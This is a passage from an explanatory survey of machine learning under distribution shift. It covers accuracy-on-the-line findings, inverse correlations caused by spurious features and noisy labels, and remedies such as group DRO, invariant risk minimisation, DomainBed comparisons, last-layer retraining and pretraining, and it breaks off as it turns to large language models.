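| Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 6.2 | 0.47 |
| cuda-convnet | 88.5% | 77.5% | 11.0 | 0.44 |
| Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 0.45 |

The worst model lost four times as much accuracy as the best in percentage points, but all the models lost about the same amount on the probit scale. The slope of 1.69 therefore doesn't mean that better models lost less accuracy under the shift on every scale.

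With these axes, the dots for many shifts fell close to a straight line. The table gives R², the share of the variation in target accuracy that the line accounts for.

| Source | Target | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | A rebuilt test set, CIFAR-10.2 | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR10 | Same categories, images from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR10 | Same images with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
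| ImageNet | The rebuilt test set | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Animal photographs | New cameras, pretrained networks | 66 | 0.881 |
| Animal photographs | New cameras, networks trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

Changing a model's size, regularisation, training time or number of training examples usually moved it along the line rather than off it. Existing theory had not predicted this regularity. A typical bound limits how far apart the two accuracies can be, given the distance between the distributions, but allows any pattern within that limit.

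The line can be used to predict how models will rank on the target, and to predict a new model's target accuracy once the line has been fitted to other models. A close fit doesn't mean the shift gap is small, because the dots could lie on a perfect line even if every model lost 20 points on the target.

Miller and colleagues also reported that the relation was weaker for some artificial corruptions, including random pixel noise, and for a different division of the animal photographs. The clearest exception was Camelyon17, where models with 95% held-out accuracy scored from about 50%, the level of random guessing, to 95% at a new hospital. The spread remained when the researchers averaged each model's accuracy over ten training runs, and strong data augmentation only reduced it.

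### The case that harmful shortcuts are rare

In the first version of the cow and camel example, the background rule has higher held-out accuracy, but the shape rule is far more accurate on target data where the background is uninformative. If models differed mainly in how much they used the background, a plot of target accuracy against held-out accuracy would slope downwards.

If real plots nearly always slope upwards, it seems that shortcuts of this kind are rare in practice and that developers should just maximise held-out accuracy. Miller and colleagues wrote that improving held-out performance reliably improved OOD performance, but left open whether this was the best way to improve it. In a later study of many datasets, Wenzel and colleagues found several other patterns, but no case in which models with higher held-out accuracy did worse OOD because they relied on spurious features.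 Consistent with this view, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) found that carefully tuned ERM performed as well as methods designed for new distributions.

Mania and Sra's explanation limits how far the conclusion extends. They derive the line from two conditions: each example is about as likely on the target as on the source, and a model seldom gets an example right that a more accurate model gets wrong. This explanation implies that many benchmarks contain only mild shifts. The background rule breaks the second condition because it gets cows on sand wrong and the shape rule gets them right.

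### Inverse correlations in real data

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) suspected that earlier studies had missed downward slopes because of which models those studies compared. They returned to Camelyon17 and again retrained only the final layer, using ten networks that differed in their seeds. For each network, they used ten new seeds and between one and ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 classifiers in total.

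Within almost all of the ten networks, the classifiers with higher held-out accuracy did worse at the new hospital. But their held-out accuracies differed so little that the trend was hard to see. The researchers then trained 24,000 more classifiers with a penalty that made them rely on different features, which produced a much wider range of accuracies. Accuracy at the new hospital first rose with held-out accuracy, then fell as held-out accuracy kept rising.

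They could also make the trend disappear by keeping only the ordinary classifiers trained for ten passes and plotting all ten networks together. The dots then formed a vertical line, as in the study by Wenzel and colleagues, because the networks differed so much at the new hospital that pooling them hid the trend within each network.

Inverse correlations also occur without the penalty. Teney and colleagues used ordinary training methods on five other datasets and found an inverse correlation in four, though its strength varied. On Waterbirds, held-out accuracy and target accuracy peaked at different points in training, so a developer who stopped at the best held-out score would have missed the best target accuracy.

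This is good evidence that the trade-off exists in data researchers use, but it doesn't show how common it is. On Camelyon17, the trade-off is also most obvious among classifiers that a developer would be unlikely to train.

### Noisy labels

Wrong labels in the training data can turn a positive correlation between held-out accuracy and accuracy elsewhere into a negative one. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, divided MNIST's digits into 0–4 and 5–9, gave some of them the wrong label, and coloured them so that colour was correlated with the label. They trained networks until the training error was zero, then tested them on digits with correct labels and a weaker correlation between colour and label. Accuracy on the test digits rose with held-out accuracy when there was little label noise, but fell as held-out accuracy rose when there was more.

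They repeated this with more than 400 networks trained on satellite images, in which the region of the world was correlated with the label. With clean labels, the correlation between held-out and target accuracy was positive. When they added label noise with a probability of 0.5, the correlation was negative among networks that had fitted every training label. It was positive, though weaker than with clean labels, among networks that had not done so because training stopped early or the network was small or strongly regularised. A further experiment suggests that the noise made the relationship between the two accuracies negative only in combination with the spurious correlation between region and label.

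Their explanation involves *nuisance features*, which are irrelevant to the task. A model can't fit a wrong label using features that point to the right one, so it must put some weight on nuisance features of that example. Each weight may be tiny, but a model that memorises many wrong labels puts weight on many nuisance features, and a distribution shift can change many of them at once.

For a linear classifier, they prove that a shift in the nuisance features makes a correctly classified example of the positive class go wrong with a probability of at least 1 − exp(−Γ), where

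Γ = m · (τγ − C/m)² / (2σ²M²)

Here m is the number of nuisance features the classifier uses, and their weights are between τ and M in size. On average, the shift moves each of these features by γ in the direction that lowers the score, with a random spread of σ. C is the highest score the classifier gives to any example, and the theorem requires C to be no more than mτγ, the smallest average drop in score that the shift can cause.

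Suppose every nuisance weight is 0.01, γ is 0.2, σ is 1 and C is 1. Each feature then lowers the score by 0.002 on average. The shift causes an error at least 28% of the time with 600 such features, and at least 99.3% of the time with 1,000.

More data can make this worse, because a larger training set contains more wrong labels to memorise. In simulations with a linear model and noisy labels, a larger training set raised held-out accuracy but lowered target accuracy.

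Noise with a probability of 0.5 is extreme, and the theorem assumes that the shift pushes against the classifier's weights. A shift in the opposite direction would raise the scores. The experiments show that accuracy on the line can fail for a reason unrelated to how the developer chose the target, but they don't show how much noise would cause this in real datasets.

### Benchmarks without a harmful shift

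Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, accept that models' accuracy on shifted data often rises linearly with their held-out accuracy. But they argue that most benchmarks can't show whether a model relies on spurious features, because the shifts in those benchmarks don't make such features harmful.

*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, an earlier workshop paper by three of the same researchers, states the condition in words. The spurious correlation must either reverse on the target or become sufficiently weak compared with the noise. On benchmarks that meet this condition, held-out and target accuracy don't have a strong positive correlation.

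The cow and camel example shows why a smaller change is not enough. The shape rule becomes more accurate than the background rule only when the background indicates the right animal in fewer than 90% of the target photographs. If a benchmark uses photographs from another country and the background is right in 92% of them, the distribution has shifted but the dots still slope upwards.

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a 2019 study in which a network learned to detect collapsed lungs partly from chest tubes, which doctors insert after diagnosis. The network would also pass a test at a second hospital if the patients there had their tubes in, but it would fail on the undiagnosed patients who need it most.

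Salaudeen and colleagues audited the leading datasets and found that most showed accuracy on the line, which by this condition made them unsuitable for testing reliance on shortcuts. This agrees with *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), which reports that the creators of NICO++, a collection of 200,000 images, measured the shifts in earlier datasets and found a narrow range. Salaudeen and colleagues suggest looking for events that change correlations abruptly, such as a pandemic.

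They also recommend that researchers give priority to benchmarks without accuracy on the line. This makes sense for comparing methods that are supposed to resist shortcuts. But benchmarks chosen this way can't show how often shortcuts do harm in practice, because they leave out the cases where held-out accuracy is a good guide. A benchmark without the line isn't necessarily suitable either, since the line also disappears when a shift is so severe that every model fails.

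How often a held-out score misleads depends on the shifts that deployed models meet, and no benchmark collection is a representative sample of those.

### Subsets where the relation reverses

A target set can contain a harmful shift even if its average accuracy follows the line. Suppose that in three-quarters of the target photographs, the background matches the animal as it did in training. As held-out accuracy rises across a series of models, accuracy on these photographs rises from 80% to 95%, but accuracy on the remaining quarter falls from 60% to 40%. Average accuracy still rises, from 75% to 81%.

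Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, built a method called OODSelect to find such subsets without knowing in advance what their members have in common:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the source and measure their held-out accuracy.
2. Record which target examples each model classifies correctly.
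3. Choose a subset size, S, and give every target example a selection weight between 0 and 1.
4. Adjust the weights by gradient descent so that accuracy on the selected examples has the lowest possible correlation with held-out accuracy. A penalty keeps the sum of the weights close to S.
5. Measure the correlation again on models that played no part in the selection.

The last step matters because searching through so many subsets would turn up a negative correlation among the original models by chance. If the correlation stays negative for new models, something about the examples must be causing it.

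For each dataset, the table gives the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. The two Camelyon17 rows use different hospitals as the target.

| Dataset | Target examples | Largest subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments, toxic or not | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Objects from four photo datasets (VLCS) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
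| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Wild animals, new camera location | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Objects, photographs to sketches (PACS) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

Beery and colleagues collected the wild animal photographs. Across all the images from the new location, the correlation was 0.89, but in a subset of 1,000 it was −0.77. The subset included partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots, and left out pictures such as those of centred bobcats in daylight.

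For the chest X-rays, the researchers trained 1,800 models on four collections to detect any abnormality in an image, and tested them on a fifth. The correlation was 0.86 over the whole fifth collection and −0.60 in the subset of 55,000. Models that did better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs, and on those with an enlarged central chest. The share of normal X-rays was almost the same in the subset (39%) as in the whole collection (38%), so a different mix of labels does not explain the reversal.

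To check whether the method just picks hard or mislabelled images, the researchers selected the images that models misclassified most often, and found a correlation near zero. A better model has no disadvantage on an image that nearly every model gets wrong. A negative correlation requires images that weaker models tend to get right and stronger ones tend to get wrong. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation, and so, in general, did the images least like the training data. The correlation also stayed negative when the researchers selected images using some types of network and tested the result on others, though its strength changed.

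This check does not fully exclude wrong labels. If an image of a healthy lung is labeled "abnormal", a better model is more likely to answer "normal" and be marked wrong, while weaker models split between the two answers. Such images would produce a negative correlation even if no model used a shortcut, and they need not be among the images that models misclassify most often.

The size of a subset can also mislead. Jarvis (2026), in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, quotes one of the researchers, Marzyeh Ghassemi, as saying that the best average model could be the worst for 6% to 75% of new data. The correlations don't establish that. A correlation of −0.3 or −0.6 across hundreds of models is compatible with the best average model ranking in the middle on the subset. The subset may also contain many images on which models with higher held-out accuracy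 do no better or worse, as long as they do badly enough on the rest to make the correlation negative. If accuracy on 77% of the X-rays falls by one point while overall accuracy rises, accuracy on the remaining 23% must rise by more than 3.3 points.

The result still undermines the argument that accuracy on the line shows shortcuts are rare. We would see a strongly positive average if no shortcut did any harm, but also if shortcuts helped on some target examples and hurt on others.

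### What a developer can infer from a better held-out score

A developer who has labelled examples from the target can plot several of their own models and see which pattern the points form. Teney and colleagues describe five patterns, four of which Wenzel and colleagues had observed.

| Pattern | Likely cause | What a higher held-out score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The two accuracies rise together | Mild shift | Higher average accuracy on the target |
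| Similar held-out accuracy, varied target accuracy | Underspecification | Nothing about the target |
| Low target accuracy for every model | Severe shift | Nothing, because no model transfers |
| No clear trend | Underspecification, with some poorly fitted models | Little about the target |
| Target accuracy falls as held-out accuracy rises | Reliance on features that mislead on the target | Lower accuracy on the target |

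Each pretrained network should have its own plot, because pooling the networks hid the slope on Camelyon17. Each plot should include several stages of each training run and separate scores for any groups that matter, such as patients with a particular condition.

Baek and colleagues found that the rate at which pairs of neural networks agree often follows a line too. Agreement can be measured on unlabelled target examples, so it offers some evidence about whether the models' accuracy follows a line, but networks that share a shortcut will also agree when they are all wrong.

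Without data from the target, the developer has to judge what will change. The developer can reasonably expect a model with a higher held-out score to do better on new cases collected in a similar way, as with the rebuilt ImageNet, or on later satellite images of the same kinds of places. The score is a poor guide if the new cases come from a hospital with different staining or equipment, or if a feature that predicts the label in training may not predict it in the new cases.

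Whether a gain in held-out accuracy carries over to other data also depends on what produced it. For the models that Miller and colleagues tested, more examples from the same source or a larger model usually raised both accuracies along the same line. The pneumonia networks that Zech and colleagues trained gained held-out accuracy when the hospital became a better guide to the diagnosis, but their scores in Indiana tended to fall. If held-out accuracy rises suddenly after a developer adds a second data source, or after a network starts to memorise labels known to be noisy, that is a reason to test the model on data from somewhere else.

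## From 2019: Changing the objective or the data

When a shortcut's loss on the source is lower than or equal to the intended feature's, the pooled training examples give ERM no basis for avoiding the shortcut, so a remedy has to add information. Researchers have proposed many methods since 2019, and for each it is most useful to ask what information it requires beyond the inputs and their labels.

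### Training for the worst group

*Group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO) needs to know which group each training example belongs to. In the cow and camel example, the groups are cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand. ERM minimises the average loss over all the photographs, while group DRO minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest:

minimise over f: max over groups g of R_g(f)

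Here R_g(f) is the model's average loss on group g. In the first version of the example, where both cues are sometimes wrong, the background rule has an average error of 5%, but it misclassifies every cow on sand. The shape rule has an error of 10% in each of the four groups. ERM therefore returns the background rule, and group DRO returns the shape rule. Using group DRO instead of ERM raises the average error on the source from 5% to 10% and lowers the worst-group error from 100% to 10%.

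This also limits the error on any target that mixes the same groups in different proportions, because the error on a mixture can't exceed the error on its worst group. It doesn't help with groups that have no training examples, such as cows on sand in the version where both cues are perfect.

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) tested the method on Waterbirds, a dataset they made by pasting birds cut from photographs onto pictures of water or land. In the training set of 4,795 images, 95% of the birds had the matching background, and only 56 images showed waterbirds on land. Their algorithm gives each group a weight, raises the weights of groups with high losses during training, and counts each example in proportion to its group's weight.

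With ordinary settings, group DRO helped less than hoped. A large network can fit every training example, and a model with zero loss on every group is optimal under both objectives. On CelebA, a set of celebrity faces in which few blond people are men, ERM and group DRO both reached a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%. The networks had fitted the training examples from the rare groups but did badly on new ones, so the problem was a large generalisation gap in one small group.

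Sagawa and colleagues then stopped the networks from fitting the data perfectly, either by penalizing large weights much more strongly or by ending training after one pass through the data. The table shows test accuracy on Waterbirds.

| Training | ERM, average | ERM, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary penalty, long training | 97.3% | 60.0% | 97.4% | 76.9% |
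| Strong penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| One pass | 93.8% | 6.7% | 93.2% | 86.0% |

Regularisation alone made ERM much worse for the rare group. A regularised model can't fit every training image, and its average loss is lowest when the errors fall on the 56 images in that group. Group DRO needs regularisation because without it, its objective and ERM's have the same solution.

Small groups still had larger generalisation gaps, so the researchers added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a tuned constant. The added term is about eight times as large for waterbirds on land as for landbirds on land, the biggest group. Adding it raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

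A simpler method is to give every group the same total weight, a form of importance weighting. This worked nearly as well on Waterbirds, at 88.0% compared with 91.4% for group DRO after a wider search of settings. On MultiNLI, with groups defined by the label and by whether the hypothesis contained a negation, equal weights gave 64.8%, below ERM's 66.4% and group DRO's 77.7%. The fixed weights seem to have overemphasised the rarest group. Weighting also can't correct a geometric skew, because it doesn't change the largest-margin boundary.

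The group labels don't have to be exact. In one test on CelebA, the researchers replaced the attribute "male" with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, which made 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy on the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the right labels and 37.8% for ERM. But someone still had to suspect that sex, or something closely related to it, was the shortcut.

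### One classifier for every environment

*Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM) requires only a record of where each example came from, such as the hospital, camera or country. Arjovsky and colleagues call these sources *environments*. If cows stand on grass in 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% of those from another, the difference suggests that grass is an unreliable sign of a cow, even though nobody has labelled the backgrounds.

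IRM treats the model as two parts. A representation Φ turns each input into features, and a classifier w turns the features into an answer. The aim is to find a Φ on which a single w has the lowest possible loss in every training environment at once:

minimise over Φ and w: Σ R_e(w∘Φ), where w also minimises R_e(w∘Φ) for every environment e

Solving this exactly would require a separate optimisation for each environment at every step. The practical version, IRMv1, lets Φ produce the final output and fixes w at the number 1. It then minimises

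Σ [ R_e(Φ) + λ · (slope of R_e(w·Φ) at w = 1)² ]

The first term is the loss that ERM minimises. The second is a penalty on the *gradient*, or slope, of the loss with respect to w. If making all the model's outputs slightly larger or smaller would lower the loss in environment e, the slope is not zero and the penalty is positive. The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty.

Arjovsky and colleagues tested this on coloured digits. The label indicates whether the digit is in 0–4 or 5–9, but they flipped it in 25% of images, so the digit predicts the label correctly 75% of the time. They then coloured each image red or green. The colour matched the label in 80% of images in the first training environment, 90% in the second and 10% in the test environment.

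The penalty counts against colour because no single output for colour is best in both environments. With the logistic loss, the best output for a cue that is right with probability p is its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). For colour this is 1.39 in the first environment and 2.20 in the second, while for the digit it is 1.10 in both. A model that uses only colour and fits the pooled data, where colour is right 85% of the time, has an output of 1.73, which is too high for the first environment and too low for the second. The slopes are 0.087 and −0.087, and their squares add up to about 0.015. The digit's loss, summed over the two environments, is about 0.28 higher than colour's. The objective is therefore lower for the digit than for every rule based on colour alone only when λ is above about 20.

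| Model | Accuracy, training environments | Accuracy, test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible digit rule | 75% | 75% |

IRM achieved most of the improvement in test accuracy that a network gets when colour is removed from the images. It needed two training environments in which the shortcut differed in strength, but it didn't need colour labels or images from the test environment.

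### When the environments do not expose the shortcut

If colour had matched the label 85% of the time in both environments, IRM would have kept it, because it would have looked as stable as the digit and more predictive. Arjovsky and colleagues accept that two random halves of one dataset are useless as environments, because both follow the same distribution. They also warn that splitting data by an arbitrary variable can create new spurious correlations. Their guarantee covers linear models and requires more environments as the number of input dimensions grows. They could not prove an equivalent guarantee for nonlinear models.

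Even when training environments differ, there may be too few of them. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020), Elan Rosenfeld and colleagues show that a linear model can satisfy IRM's condition while using spurious features if there are no more training environments than spurious features. Suppose the label is y and there are two spurious features with equal, independent noise. The first averages 3y in one environment and y in the other, while the second averages y and then 3y. Neither feature has a stable relation to the label, but their sum averages 4y in both environments, so the same classifier on the sum is optimal in both. That classifier fails in a new environment where both features' relations to the label reverse. A third training environment in which both features average y would have shown that the sum isn't stable either. Rosenfeld and colleagues also find that, for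 nonlinear models, IRM can fail badly unless the test data resemble the training data, even though IRM was meant to handle test data that differ.

The practical version has another weakness: its penalty can be zero for a model that is not invariant. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reports variations of the coloured-digit experiment in which IRMv1 fails. A small calculation with squared loss, and labels of +1 and −1, shows how the penalty can miss a dependence on colour. Let the digit be right 90% of the time and colour 80% and 75% of the time in the two training environments. A model that always sides with the digit, with an output of 0.96 when colour agrees and 0.29 when it doesn't, has a slope of zero in both environments. Its average loss is 0.32, compared with 0.36 for the best model that uses only the digit, so no value of λ makes IRMv1 choose the digit-only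 model over it. In an environment where colour is right 10% of the time, its loss rises to 0.76, while the other model's stays at 0.36. (Its yes-or-no answers don't change, because colour affects only its confidence.)

Independent tests of IRM have had mixed results. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) tested it on a new set of coloured digits, with two colours for each label. The paper divided the data into environments in two different ways, and IRM did no better than ERM with either, although a greyscale model worked perfectly. In one division, the two colours of a label appeared in a 60 to 40 ratio in one environment and 40 to 60 in the other. If each colour belonged to only one label, colour predicted the label perfectly in both environments, so IRM would not have discouraged the model from using it.

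Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, got much better results on text by building environments in which the shortcut clearly varied. Developers need to know a good deal about a shortcut already to design such environments. The researchers tested three ways a shortcut can arise on each of three datasets. In one, they inserted a word that matched the label 70% of the time in the first environment, 90% in the second and never in the test set. IRM beat ERM on the reversed test data in all nine settings, by 6.9 to 58.1 points, and lost 2.2 to 11.7 points on data like the training set. They also cite a 2021 study of natural language inference by Dranker and colleagues, in which IRM helped little with MultiNLI's existing genres as environments and more when the researchers designed environments around a known bias.

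### DomainBed

Most papers on these methods reported improvements over ERM, but they used different datasets, networks and amounts of tuning. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed to compare ERM with eight alternatives under the same conditions. It has seven datasets, each divided into domains, such as photographs and sketches or different camera locations. Their carefully tuned ERM matched or beat the alternatives on average, and beat every result that earlier papers had reported.

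The differences between methods were small. *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) reproduces results from DomainBed's repository for six of the datasets. Average accuracy was 70.9% for ERM, 70.6% for IRM and 70.1% for group DRO. CORAL, which aligns feature statistics across domains, had the highest average of the seven methods listed, at 71.8%.

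On coloured digits, IRM scored 52.0% and ERM 51.5%, a gap of 0.5 points compared with 50 in the original experiment. Model selection probably explains much of the difference. A developer with only held-out images from the training environments will measure about 85% accuracy for a colour rule and at most 75% for a digit rule. Tuning λ by that score means choosing a λ too small to have an effect, so the selected model relies on colour even though a larger λ would have removed that shortcut.

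How the settings were chosen affected ERM too. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose them using held-out images from the training domains, ERM's accuracy on coloured digits was 52.0%. It was 34.2% when they chose them by leaving out one training domain at a time, and 58.5% when they used images from the test domain, which a developer would not normally have. They conclude that a method is incomplete without a rule for selecting models. *ERM++* (2023) describes a better-tuned version of ERM that outperformed both the earlier baseline and the newest alternatives on DomainBed.

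DomainBed, which people sometimes read as a defence of ERM, compares ERM with its rivals rather than with what is achievable. ERM's average accuracy was 47.2% on the wildlife photographs that Beery and colleagues collected. On coloured digits, ERM scores 17.1% in an environment where the greyscale network reaches 73%. The comparison is good evidence that nobody had an adequate general replacement for ERM in 2020, but it does little to show that ERM's reliance on shortcuts is harmless, especially since most of these benchmarks contain shifts too mild for a shortcut to do much harm.

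The cause of the spurious correlation also matters. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* compares ERM and IRM in theory for three causes. In the first, the intended feature fully determines the label, but the collection process selects some combinations of features more often than others. Both methods learn the ideal rule in this case, given enough data. Only IRM learns it in the other two cases, where a hidden factor influences both the label and the spurious feature, or the label itself produces the spurious feature. Arjovsky and colleagues had similarly argued that when people label pictures by looking at them, the relation between picture and label tends to be stable, so ERM should do well. They expected ERM to do worse where the label comes from elsewhere, as when a biopsy supplies the diagnosis for an X-ray.

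### Retraining the last layer

Group DRO and IRM change how the whole network learns. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), by Polina Kirichenko and colleagues, leaves the network almost untouched. The method, also called deep feature reweighting, has three steps:

1. Train a network with ordinary ERM.
2. Use group labels to assemble a small set with equal numbers from every group.
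3. Freeze the network's internal features and retrain only the final linear layer on the balanced set.

The first version of the cow and camel example shows why this can work. Suppose the network already computes both shape and background. On the source data, a logistic final layer gives background a weight of ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94, and shape a weight of ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.20, so the prediction follows background whenever the two disagree. If the layer is instead fitted to a balanced set, where background is right half the time, the weight on background becomes ln(0.5/0.5), or zero, while the weight on shape stays at 2.20.

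Kirichenko and colleagues found that this simple procedure matched or beat more elaborate methods on standard benchmarks, including worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. No choice of final weights could have produced that result unless the network's features already described the birds well enough. The failure on the rare groups therefore came mostly from how the final layer combined those features.

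Results on the tissue images that Teney and colleagues studied support the same interpretation, since new final layers trained on the old features reached much higher accuracy at new hospitals. So do the experiments by Grunenwald and colleagues, who also froze a pretrained language model and trained only a linear layer on top. But this interpretation can't hold for every network. When Shah and colleagues shuffled everything except the simplest feature, their networks' outputs hardly changed, and gradient starvation can stop a network from learning a second feature at all. Developers can test whether a network has learned features beyond the shortcut by retraining its last layer, which takes little compute, if they have labelled examples where the shortcut fails.

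### Doing without group labels

Several methods replace group labels with an assumption about training. Just Train Twice, for example, trains an ordinary model, then trains a second model with more weight on the examples that model got wrong. This works if the first model relied on the shortcut, so that its errors fall mainly on the rare groups. Mislabelled examples also end up among the errors, so they get extra weight too.

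In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) change the data in a similar way. They train one network to learn whatever is easiest, then a second to learn what the first did not. The two networks' losses indicate how hard the spurious and intended parts of each image are to learn, and the method uses them to choose a subset for ordinary training (ERM). Training on a subset with 10% of the Waterbirds training images raised ERM's worst-group accuracy by 11.33 points. The method depends on the first network learning the shortcut before the intended feature, which simplicity bias makes likely but does not guarantee.

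Unlabelled examples from the target can also help. Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, estimate how labels depend on inputs in each of several sources, then train the model to perform well under the worst mixture of those relations on inputs close to the target examples. If there is only one source, they treat random subsets of it as separate sources, hoping that some will contain an unusual share of a rare group. They report large improvements on Waterbirds, CelebA and coloured digits, especially when target examples were scarce.

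### Choosing a model with few rare examples

Even if training needs no group labels, tuning usually needs them, because the developer has to know whether a setting improved accuracy on the worst group. Sagawa and colleagues made tuning easier by putting half of each type of bird in their Waterbirds validation and test sets on the wrong background, and they warn that a realistic, skewed validation set would make tuning noisier. If the validation set had been as skewed as the training set, it would have contained about 14 waterbirds on land instead of well over 100. At a true accuracy of 80%, the margin of error is about 21 points with 14 images and 7 points with 130.

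Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested several methods with little data, very strong spurious correlations, and validation sets that had the same correlations as the training data. They found that having so few rare examples made both model selection and tuning unreliable. For the methods that needed group labels, they also used an automated tool that found groups by clustering maps of the pixels that had influenced a network's answers. The tool worked poorly with complex features and very small groups.

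Methods based on explaining a model's answers generally did better than group DRO and last-layer retraining. The most consistent was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which edits training images until the model changes its answer and adds suitable edited images to the training set. The result needs independent confirmation, because Bender also led the 2023 paper that introduced the method. The comparison applied group DRO to a network that had already learned the shortcut, whereas developers usually apply it from the start of training. The finding about small validation sets doesn't depend on which method performed best.

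### A stable feature can be hard to find

IRM's critics had mostly asked whether the training environments contain enough information to identify the intended feature. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that even with enough information, an algorithm may be unable to find the feature in a reasonable time.

In this construction, each input is a long list of numbers plus one spurious number. The label depends on the list only through a weighted sum of a few unknown entries. The spurious number is the label times a factor that differs between environments, plus noise. Only one combination of the inputs is both as predictive as possible and stable across environments. An exhaustive search over candidate combinations would find it from a number of examples that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

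The number of candidates grows much faster. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten entries from a list of 1,000, and checking them all at a billion per second would take over eight million years. In a proof that needs only two environments, Zhou and colleagues show that any polynomial-time algorithm that found the combination, even approximately, would solve a statistical search problem they assume is hard. A well-known conjecture about finding a hidden, fully connected group in a random network motivates this assumption, but they don't claim that the assumption follows directly from existing results about that problem.

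The result rules out a general guarantee that enough data from suitable environments will let a fast algorithm learn the stable rule. But it is about specially constructed worst cases, so it doesn't show that birds are hard to separate from their backgrounds. In the construction, the intended feature would also be hard to find even without the spurious number.

Zhou and colleagues also study how different the environments need to be. They measure the difference by γ, roughly the largest gap between environments in the average value of a spurious feature once the intended feature is fixed. If γ is zero, the stable rule can be impossible to identify from any amount of data. In one of their models, the number of examples needed is proportional to 1/γ², so halving γ quadruples the data required. The differences also have to cover every spurious direction. A few very different hospitals can therefore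 be more useful than many similar ones, and a developer can check how much the correlations vary between hospitals before concluding that the algorithm is at fault.

### Broader data

A developer can also keep ERM and change the training data. Suppose a share s of the training photographs comes from a second collection, in which cows and camels stand on grass and sand equally often. The background then predicts the animal correctly in 0.95 − 0.45s of the training photographs, which is below the 90% accuracy of shape when s is more than one in nine. With s above that threshold and enough photographs, ERM returns the shape rule without group labels or a new objective.

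Adding a million photographs from the original source would not change which feature ERM learns or its shift gap, because the background would still predict the correct label in 95% of them. In tests by Miller and colleagues, more data from one source often raised accuracy on data from other sources, but here it would not make ERM more likely to learn shape.

The largest changes to the data have come from *pretraining*, in which a network learns from a huge, varied dataset before it learns the task. In *Feature Contamination*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) describe pretraining on more diverse data as the most effective known way to improve OOD performance, citing comparisons that other researchers published in 2020 and 2022. In their own tests, linear classifiers on top of pretrained networks such as CLIP did better on shifted images than the trend among ordinary models would predict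 from their held-out accuracy.

The advantage is hard to transfer without the data. Zhang and colleagues trained networks to copy pretrained ones. The copies reached similar held-out accuracy, but on shifted versions of ImageNet they closed only about half of the robustness gap between ordinary and pretrained networks.

Pretraining may have helped partly because its data already contain images like those in the "shifted" test sets, in which case the tests are no longer out-of-distribution in the original sense. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this, but cite a 2024 study that found CLIP remained robust after such images were removed from its pretraining data. They also note that pretrained models can do worse on data unlike what they were pretrained on.

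Broad pretraining doesn't remove spurious features from a network's output. Ramos and colleagues found that CLIP's output still carries traces of the camera and of image compression. Fazla and Hashemi show pairs of Waterbirds images that share a background and that CLIP rates as very similar, even when the birds look quite different. A few chosen pairs are only an illustration, and a classifier trained on CLIP's output could still ignore the background. Whether it does depends on the classifier's training examples. If nearly all the waterbirds in those examples are on water, ERM can learn the shortcut again in the last layer.

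## From 2020: Large language models

Large language models take broad pretraining much further. Their developers train one network on a large part of the public web, then use it for many tasks without collecting a separate training set for each. OpenAI's GPT-3 made this approach widely known in 2020. The training data is varied enough to include cows on grass, on sand and in almost any other setting, but a low loss on it still doesn't guarantee good answers to people's questions.

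### The loss on web text

Developers split the training text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and the network learns to predict each token from the ones before it. If the network gives the actual next token a probability of p, the loss on that token is −ln p. The training loss is the average over all the tokens, so it is an empirical risk, and minimising it is still ERM.

The generalisation gap can be very small, even for a network with billions of weights. If training uses each passage only once, the loss on a new batch, measured before the network trains on it, is a held-out loss. Duplicated passages are the main exception.

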